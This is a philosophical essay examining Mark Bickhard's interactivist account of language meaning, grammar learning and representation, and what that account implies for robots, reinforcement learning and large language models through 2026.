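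The paycheck sentence is a good counterexample to the idea that a pronoun is just another name for what an earlier phrase named, but it does not refute theories that explain meaning by truth conditions. In 1979 the linguist Robin Cooper proposed, within such a theory, that a pronoun can stand for a function supplied by the context, here the function from men to their paychecks. Both accounts reuse *P*, so the sentence is not evidence for one over the other.

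### Truth, meaning and the updating of contexts

Bickhard argues that truth and falsity belong to the representations that people have as a result of an utterance, not to the utterance itself, just as a number can be prime but the function "add two" cannot. If Ann tells Ben that the shop is shut, their shared understanding may now represent the shop as shut, and that representation is true or false. The meaning of her words is their power to change situations in this way.

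Bickhard's account changes the usual division of the study of language into syntax (how words combine), semantics (what they mean) and pragmatics (how people use them). Many linguists place truth conditions in semantics, but Bickhard moves truth to pragmatics, as something that speakers may aim at. He takes the basic meaning of words to be their effect on a situation, which is usually assigned to pragmatics. Syntax then depends on which operators can work together, so it cannot be purely formal. Bickhard adds that the mere possibility of his account shows that the usual division depends on a theory.

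In truth-conditional semantics, to know what a sentence means is to know how the world would have to be for it to be true. Such theories can allow for context. The philosopher David Kaplan gave words like "I" a "character", a rule that determines their content from the context, so "I" refers to whoever is speaking. Kaplan applied this idea to a limited class of words, while Bickhard accepts something like it for all of language. One advantage of the truth-conditional approach is that its rules for words such as "every" and "not" let a linguist calculate which sentences follow from which. Bickhard describes the kind of operation a word performs, but he gives no comparable rules.

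Dynamic semantics comes much closer to his view. Robert Stalnaker proposed in the 1970s that a conversation has a context made up of the possible states of the world that the speakers have not yet ruled out. If they accept that it is raining, they rule out every state in which it is dry. In the early 1980s Hans Kamp and Irene Heim independently extended this kind of idea to pronouns. After "A man walked in", the context contains an entry for a man, and "He sat down" adds information to that entry. Heim identified the meaning of a sentence with its power to change a context, which is very close to what Bickhard had proposed in 1980. Dynamic theories can also define truth through the change that a sentence makes, so Bickhard's account is not distinctive in treating sentences as operators or in making truth secondary.

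Bickhard's view of what an utterance changes sets him apart. Kamp, Groenendijk and Stokhof (2005) discuss the role of information in semantics in *Information and Philosophy of Language*, and a context in dynamic semantics usually consists of information about how the world might be. Bickhard's contexts consist of anticipations of what the people present could do, including what they could say next. Robert Campbell and Bickhard (1992), in *Some foundational questions concerning language studies*, argue that the standard approaches have incoherent logical foundations. Bickhard thinks that modelling contexts as sets of possible worlds takes representation for granted. This objection applies mainly to someone who takes possible worlds as an account of what speakers have in mind, because a linguist who uses them only to calculate inferences can leave the nature of representation to others.

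Bickhard also denies that words encode the operations they perform. Listeners have to work out what a speaker is doing, and when this is hard they try out interpretations and discard those that fail. *Intrinsic Constraints on Language* gives the example of a child who asks, "Will you chocolate my milk?" No rule of English supplies the verb, but the parent finds an operation that fits the situation. Similarly, someone who hears that "the meeting" will be at four may learn from this that there is a meeting and that they should attend. Lewis described the same kind of adjustment in 1979 as "accommodation", so dynamic theories can include it. The chocolate milk example is harder for these theories to explain, because they normally start from words whose effects are already fixed.

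### Grammar and the poverty of the stimulus

If an utterance has to change a shared understanding, some ways of combining words may be unable to do so. Bickhard uses this idea against Noam Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Chomsky observed that any finite sample of sentences is compatible with infinitely many grammars, yet children arrive at much the same grammar as the people around them, so something must limit the grammars they consider. He argued that experience does not provide these limits and concluded that they are innate. He called them universal grammar.

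One of Chomsky's examples concerns questions. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front: "Is the man who is tall happy?" A child who followed the simplest rule about word order would move the first "is" and say, "Is the man who tall is happy?" Chomsky held that children do not make this mistake, even though they seldom hear sentences that would rule it out.

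Bickhard replies that Chomsky rules out learning and concludes that the constraints on grammar are innate, when there is at least one other possibility. Some constraints come from the nature of a task. Nobody can let go of a cup and then lift it to their lips, and this is true without an innate rule or a lesson. If using language involves constraints of this kind, they could narrow the range of possible grammars without being innate.

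He tries to show what such constraints might be. A speaker who wants to change a person's web of situation knowledge must specify a place in it and a change to make there, which gives an utterance something like a subject and a predicate. Because places in the web have no names, the speaker leads the listener from whatever the listener is already attending to, one connection at a time. At a place that represents a ball, for example, the speaker can add the connection "red", but the same word would not work at a place that represents a prime number. An operation can use only what is available nearby, so an expression that depends on another must have it within reach.

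From this, Bickhard derives four principles that the linguist Jan Koster had proposed in 1987 as a version of universal grammar. The word "himself" can illustrate them, though the example is not Bickhard's. It must have an antecedent, an earlier expression from which it takes its reference, and it must have only one. The antecedent must be close enough, which is why "John thinks that Mary hurt himself" is wrong. It must also be in the right structural position, a relation linguists call c-command. "John's sister hurt himself" is wrong because "John", though near, is only part of the subject.

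The last case shows that the derivation is far from complete. Bickhard explains c-command by saying that the listener must be able to recover the antecedent from the point they have reached. But a listener can easily recover John in "John's sister hurt himself", since John is the only male person in the sentence. Recoverability alone therefore does not explain the rule. Bickhard calls the derivation programmatic and says that completing it would amount to completing a functional version of universal grammar.

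Bickhard also maintains that his objection to Chomsky would hold even if the derivation failed, because the mere possibility of a third source of constraints makes the argument by elimination invalid. This is right if Chomsky meant to prove that universal grammar must be innate. The objection is much weaker if Chomsky meant that innateness is the best available explanation of the evidence, because a rival explanation would then have to account for the same evidence at least as well. Chomsky himself proposed a third source in *Three Factors in Language Design* (2005), which adds general principles such as efficient computation to genes and experience. Those principles concern how a mind computes sentences, whereas Bickhard's concern what speakers do to a shared situation.

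Chomsky's defenders stress that grammar depends on a sentence's structure instead of its word order, but Bickhard points out that other complex skills, such as repairing engines, also involve tasks that contain smaller tasks. He also argues that children can learn from being misunderstood, a kind of feedback that the argument leaves out. Neither reply fully accounts for the question about the tall man. Being able to learn structured tasks does not explain why children would never try the simpler rule. And a listener would probably understand "Is the man who tall is happy?" well enough to answer it, so the mistake would bring little correction.

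### Innate support and Kuo's chicks

Bickhard allows that evolution may have helped children to learn language, but he denies that the help must consist of a miniature grammar. He cites the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo's work on chick embryos to show that what helps an ability develop need not resemble that ability. In Bickhard's account, the beating heart presses the embryo's head against the shell and makes it bob, and chicks in which Kuo interrupted this process were never able to peck.

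*Zing-Yang Kuo and behavior epigenesis based on animal experiments* (Qian, Chen and Guo, 2018) describes how Kuo studied the development of movement in the egg by opening a window in the shell to watch embryos without harming them, but it mentions no experiment that interrupted the bobbing. In 1953 the psychologist Daniel Lehrman used Kuo's observations to trace pecking back to head movements that begin with the heartbeat. But the order in which movements appear does not show that a chick deprived of the early ones would never peck. In the opening chapter of *The Dynamics of Behavior Development*, the 1967 book that Bickhard cites, Kuo writes that an embryo's beak movements are no more a preparation for feeding than for crying, grooming or fighting. He is rejecting the idea that the movements have a purpose, but they could still contribute to pecking.

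The reported interruption therefore needs better evidence before it can support a conclusion about language, but Bickhard's point does not depend on the interruption. For instance, an inborn tendency to look at faces contains no grammar, but it would give an infant more opportunities to learn what people do with words.

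## What the account implies for learning machines, 1995 to 2026

### Error requires output

Children can learn from being misunderstood because they have said something and can notice that it went wrong. *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science* (Bickhard and Terveen, 1995) applies a similar requirement to machines. The book traces an impasse in both fields to a single conceptual flaw, encodingism. Its argument about learning starts from the premise that a learner must be able to detect its own errors. Error requires output, because a system can fail only when it produces something and the result can differ from what it was prepared for. A system that only receives inputs has nothing to get wrong, since each input just sets off an internal state.

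One of the book's cases is a classifier corrected by a tutor. Suppose a program labels photographs as cats or dogs, and a tutor marks each label right or wrong. The program learns to produce labels that the tutor will mark right. This looks like learning which photographs show cats, but only the tutor knows that. The tutor's verdict is one more input to the program, and it works as an error signal only because the designer built the program to change when it arrives. If a careless tutor counted foxes as dogs, the program would learn that just as readily.

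A chess program that plays against itself can learn without a tutor, because losing leads it to change how it chooses moves. The designer still supplied the error criterion by making checkmate count as a loss. The program learns where its moves tend to lead, but not that some of its internal states correspond to wooden bishops, and it could play equally well with bottle caps or no physical board.

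The chess case is more favorable to machines than the tutor case, because interactivism counts knowing where one's moves lead as a kind of representation. The remaining objection to the chess program is that someone else decided what it should count as failure.

### Networks, rules and schemas

Neural networks were the main alternative to symbol-manipulating programs when the book appeared. The book concluded that a correspondence produced by training is still an encoding. In *Robots and Representations*, a paper from the late 1990s, Bickhard explains why by comparing a network with a transducer, a device that turns a physical input into a signal. Although engineers design a transducer for its task and training fits a network to its task, both sort inputs into classes. Bickhard accepts that a robot could use this sorting to decide which actions to indicate as possible.

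A later experiment makes the verdict harder to apply. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. The network's internal activity came to match the positions of the discs. When the researchers altered that activity, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Bickhard could answer that the researchers, who knew about the board, picked out this correspondence from many others. But the network also used that activity to predict legal moves, so it did more than sort inputs.

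The book also discussed *Induction* (1986), by John Holland and three colleagues, which comes closer to variation and selection. In Holland's systems, if-then rules compete to respond to a situation. Rules that contribute to success gain strength, and a procedure modelled on breeding combines strong rules into new ones. The problem, on Bickhard and Terveen's argument, is that the designer defines the features the rules can mention, so breeding produces new combinations of old encodings, like the unicorn formed from a horse and a horn.

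In a review, Shalin (2000) refers to another early learning program, BACON, which Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Herbert Simon used to rediscover results in chemistry. BACON looked for regularities in numerical data. It needed no tutor to detect that a formula did not fit, but its designers had chosen the measurements and decided what counted as a fit.

Bickhard and Terveen judged Gary Drescher's schema learner close to interactivism. Drescher described the program in *Made-Up Minds* (1991) and modelled it on Piaget's account of infancy. Each schema links a context and an action to an expected result. For example, if the hand is next to an object, moving the hand sideways should produce a feeling of touch. The program acts, records which results occur more often after an action than without it, and builds schemas from these records.

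When a schema works only part of the time, the program can create a "synthetic item", a new internal element for whatever unknown condition makes the schema succeed. An item might come to stand for an object within reach but out of sight. The designer did not supply this item, and its content depends on the success of an action. This is very close to Bickhard's idea that an indication implicitly presupposes the conditions under which it would succeed.

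### Robots that anticipate

*Robots and Representations* shows that a robot's program can make an indication with just two pointers. One points to a routine that the robot might run, and the other to a memory location that will hold a 1 if the routine ends as indicated. Neither pointer represents anything. If the robot runs the routine and the location does not hold a 1, the indication was false, and the robot can use that result to change what it does.

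When several routines are available, the robot can choose the one whose indicated outcome best serves its current targets. Bickhard argues that any general solution to the problem of choosing actions must choose them by their anticipated consequences. He concludes that moderately complex robots already have representations of their own, whether or not their designers recognise them.

Stojanov, Trajkovski and Kulakov (2006), in *Interactivism in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Intelligent Robotics*, turned this idea into a general design. They write an agent's sensory input as *S* = *f*(*A*, *E*), where *A* stands for its actions and *E* for its environment. Suppose a robot moves forward twice, and its bumper detects contact only the second time. The action was the same, so the difference must come from the environment. The robot learns about the wall through the limits the wall places on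 its actions.

Three researchers built an artificial agent called Petitagé, based on a theory in which expectations are central to learning. An innate structure determines which actions the agent can begin, an inner value system rates the outcomes, and a monitor follows the flow of action and sensation. At any moment the agent has a "situation image", the counterpart of situation knowledge, which combines its current state with indications of how that state could continue.

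These agents act, and the results of their actions can differ from what they anticipated, in Bickhard's functional sense of anticipation. But the designer provides their inner value system, so the complaint against the chess program applies to them too.

### What would give a robot a stake

Bickhard later put much more weight on this complaint. In *Giving Naturalism a Chance*, the developmental psychologist Robert Campbell (2014) lists a shift of emphasis from artificial systems to living organisms among interactivism's more recent developments. The shift is plain in *Dr. Mark Bickhard*, an interview by Faggella (2015). Asked about IBM's question-answering computer Watson, Bickhard replied that it could not think because it did not interact and, more fundamentally, because "computers simply aren't normative", meaning that nothing could be correct or incorrect for them.

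His reason is that computers, unlike candle flames and bacteria, do not have to keep themselves going. A robot's parts are more like rocks, so a robot with a flat battery can lie in a cupboard for years and start again when someone charges it. Bickhard did not rule out future robots that would have to maintain themselves. He also suggested that a robot could begin to have a stake in the world by maintaining what it had learned and what it had become through learning.

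This is hard to reconcile with *Robots and Representations*, where a robot needed only to detect that an indicated outcome had not occurred. Brain Inspired's *BI 109 Mark Bickhard* (2021), a podcast interview, summarises the stricter standard, by which an anticipation is true if acting on it helps the organism maintain itself and false if it does not. The two standards can give different results. When a frog swallows a metal pellet, its indication may be true by the first standard but is false by the second, because the pellet does not feed it.

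The stricter standard is also open to an objection. A bacterium that swims towards sugar got its error criterion from natural selection, just as the chess program that avoids checkmate got its criterion from a programmer. If a machine's error criterion is not its own because something else supplied it, the same should hold for every organism.

Bickhard can reply that what matters is how failure affects the system now, wherever the criterion came from. Campbell gives the example of a bacterium that swims up a saccharine gradient, spending energy to reach something that cannot nourish it. It will die if it keeps doing so. By contrast, a chess program that loses every game runs as well as before. The reply also fits Bickhard's treatment of the lion assembled by chance, which would have to eat despite having no evolutionary history.

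The reply identifies a real difference between bacteria and chess programs, but it creates a difficulty for the 1995 argument about learning. As far as anyone knows, the bacterium cannot learn to tell saccharin from sugar. It cannot detect its error, even though the error matters to it. The chess program does detect its losses, which do it no harm. Since learning depends on detecting error, a machine could learn from its anticipations without having anything at stake. Animals can usually detect errors that matter to them, because signals such as hunger roughly track what keeps them alive, but those signals are inherited and can mislead.

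Pacific salmon raise a further difficulty. Spawning is a success by evolutionary standards, but the salmon die afterwards, which ends their self-maintenance. Millikan's theory explains this easily. Bickhard would have to extend self-maintenance from the individual to something larger, such as the lineage, and that would bring back some of the history he wanted to exclude.

It is also unclear how fragile a robot would have to be. An engineer could add a timer that erases a robot's memory unless the robot recharges every day. The robot would then have something to lose, but only because of an added part that someone could remove. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, ask for more, proposing that an artificial agent should produce and sustain its own organisation and regulate its activity in relation to the limits of its survival.

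### Three current ways of learning

Bickhard does not seem to have published an assessment of large language models. In *The Whole Person*, he discusses artificial intelligence alongside rival theories of representation, and the published table of contents has no heading on language models. The following comparison applies his criteria to current systems, but the conclusions are not his.

| Way of learning | What varies | What selects | Who sets the error criterion | Does it anticipate results of its own actions? |
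|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | The network's connection strengths | The probability it gave to the text that actually came next | The designers | No, it anticipates text written by others |
| Reinforcement learning | The actions it tries | A reward | The designers | Often, by estimating future reward |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Computer programs | A score from an automatic evaluator | The user | Not as part of its search |

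A token is a word or part of a word. In next-token training, a language model is given a passage and assigns a probability to each token that could follow. If it gave the actual next token the probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one hundredth. The training procedure then adjusts the model's connection strengths to reduce that error. It calculates the direction of these changes from the error, so they are not blind trials, but the calculation does not show whether they will help with other passages.

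Next-token prediction is a clear advance on the classifier because no tutor has to label the text. The model's prediction can be false, and the next piece of input shows when it is. But *Robots and Representations* requires a system's output to affect its later input, and the next token in the passage will be the same whatever the model predicts. This raises a hard question for Bickhard, because a person who braces for thunder after seeing lightning does not affect the thunder either. If that person's expectation is still a trial that can fail, the model's prediction seems to be one too. He could reply that bracing prepares the person for something they will do, whereas a prediction in training prepares the model only for being scored.

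When a language model works as an agent, however, its outputs affect its inputs through the environment. It may write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, so a failed test can change what it does next. By the standard Bickhard set for robots in the 1990s, it is hard to deny that such an agent detects some of its own errors, even if its connection strengths stay fixed.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and makes rewarded ones more likely, comes closer still. Many versions also learn to estimate how much reward will follow from a situation. Call the estimate *V*(*s*) for the present situation and *V*(*s*′) for the next one, and let *r* be any reward received in between. Leaving aside the usual discount for delay, the error is

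δ = *r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*).

Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.8. After it moves and its opponent replies, its estimate is 0.3. No reward has arrived, so δ = 0 + 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, and the program lowers its estimate for the earlier position. Like the frog, it has compared an anticipated course of its own activity with the actual one. The later estimate may also be wrong, but the result of the game eventually corrects it.

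Companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming, where a checker can score the answers. Some of these methods compare the scores of several attempts at the same problem instead of estimating a score in advance, so they select among attempts without first forming an expectation about any of them.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is the closest of the three to Donald Campbell's description of learning. A language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the better ones become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs. The language model's proposals draw on what it has already learned, but the search does not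 need to predict a program's score, so selection can produce a good program without anticipation. Variation and selection may be necessary for learning, as Bickhard argues, but they do not by themselves produce representation in his sense.

### Chatbots and shared situations

When a user tells a chatbot to "make it shorter," the chatbot usually shortens the right text. On Bickhard's account, a situation convention settles what "it" refers to when people talk to each other. The exchange with the chatbot has part of the form that such a convention requires. What the user types depends on how they expect the chatbot to respond, what the chatbot produces depends on what the user has typed, and a further message can repair a mistake.

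Bickhard would probably deny that this amounts to a convention. He has argued that a robot with no stake in its own existence can have no stake in its existence as a social agent. Ann and Ben each have an interest in working out how the other sees their situation, but a chatbot has no such interest, so only the person talking to it has a coordination problem to solve. He also argues that the difference between simulated and real social life matters for understanding how social relationships can develop, and for the ethics of dealing with robots. He is answering the suggestion that social life is like running a program, where a good enough simulation is the real thing.

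A chatbot's words can still work as operators. If a chatbot in a group conversation announces that the meeting has moved to four, the people present will change their shared understanding, and each will expect the others to arrive at four. By definition, an operator turns one situation convention into another, but its source need not share the convention. Zebrowski and McGraw (2022), in *Carving Up Participation*, favour descriptions that allow for degrees, so that an artificial system can have a place in an unequal social relationship. Such a description suits the chatbot better than a choice between full participation and none.

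### The practical impasse and the claim about representation

The 1995 book was subtitled *Impasse and Solution*. If the impasse meant a limit on what engineers could build without changing their theory of representation, later systems have passed it. By 2026, AI systems were carrying out long programming projects and proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. A defender of the book could point out that many of these systems learn by acting and being corrected, much as the book recommended. But language models gained much of their ability from predicting text, before any training of that kind.

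This kind of success does not settle whether a machine represents anything for itself. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad finds ChatGPT's abilities surprising but denies that it understands, because he thinks it lacks a direct sensorimotor connection between words and the things they refer to. Bickhard's requirement is different. He holds that being connected to a thing, even through a camera, does not amount to representing it.

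Bishop and Nasuto doubt that a robot body would help. They adopt Alexander Lerchner's description of a robot in three stages: sensors turn physical forces into numbers, a program works on the numbers, and motors turn the results back into forces. The program deals only with numbers, so in their view it is as cut off from the world as a computer without a body. This would count against the robots that Bickhard defended in the 1990s as well as against chatbots. He could have answered that whether an indicated state occurs in the robot is a physical fact, however anyone interprets the numbers. He has less reason to resist their argument on his later view, because he now requires a system that maintains itself.

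Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defend the opposite position in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They argue that a language model's internal states can refer to things in the world if training selected those states for a function that involves the world. Training on human preferences could select states in this way by favouring true answers. Their argument resembles Millikan's, with training in place of evolution, and Bickhard's objections to Millikan also apply to it. The model has no access to its training history, and an exact copy without that history would give the same answers. But a defender of the argument can accept both points, as Millikan can, if they use content to explain why training produced these states.

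Bickhard's claim that AI systems lack genuine representation has become harder to test since 1995. The systems' failures once seemed to support it. Now that they succeed, he can keep the claim only by separating it from what the machines can do. To give it practical consequences again, he would have to name a task that a machine with nothing at stake could not learn.
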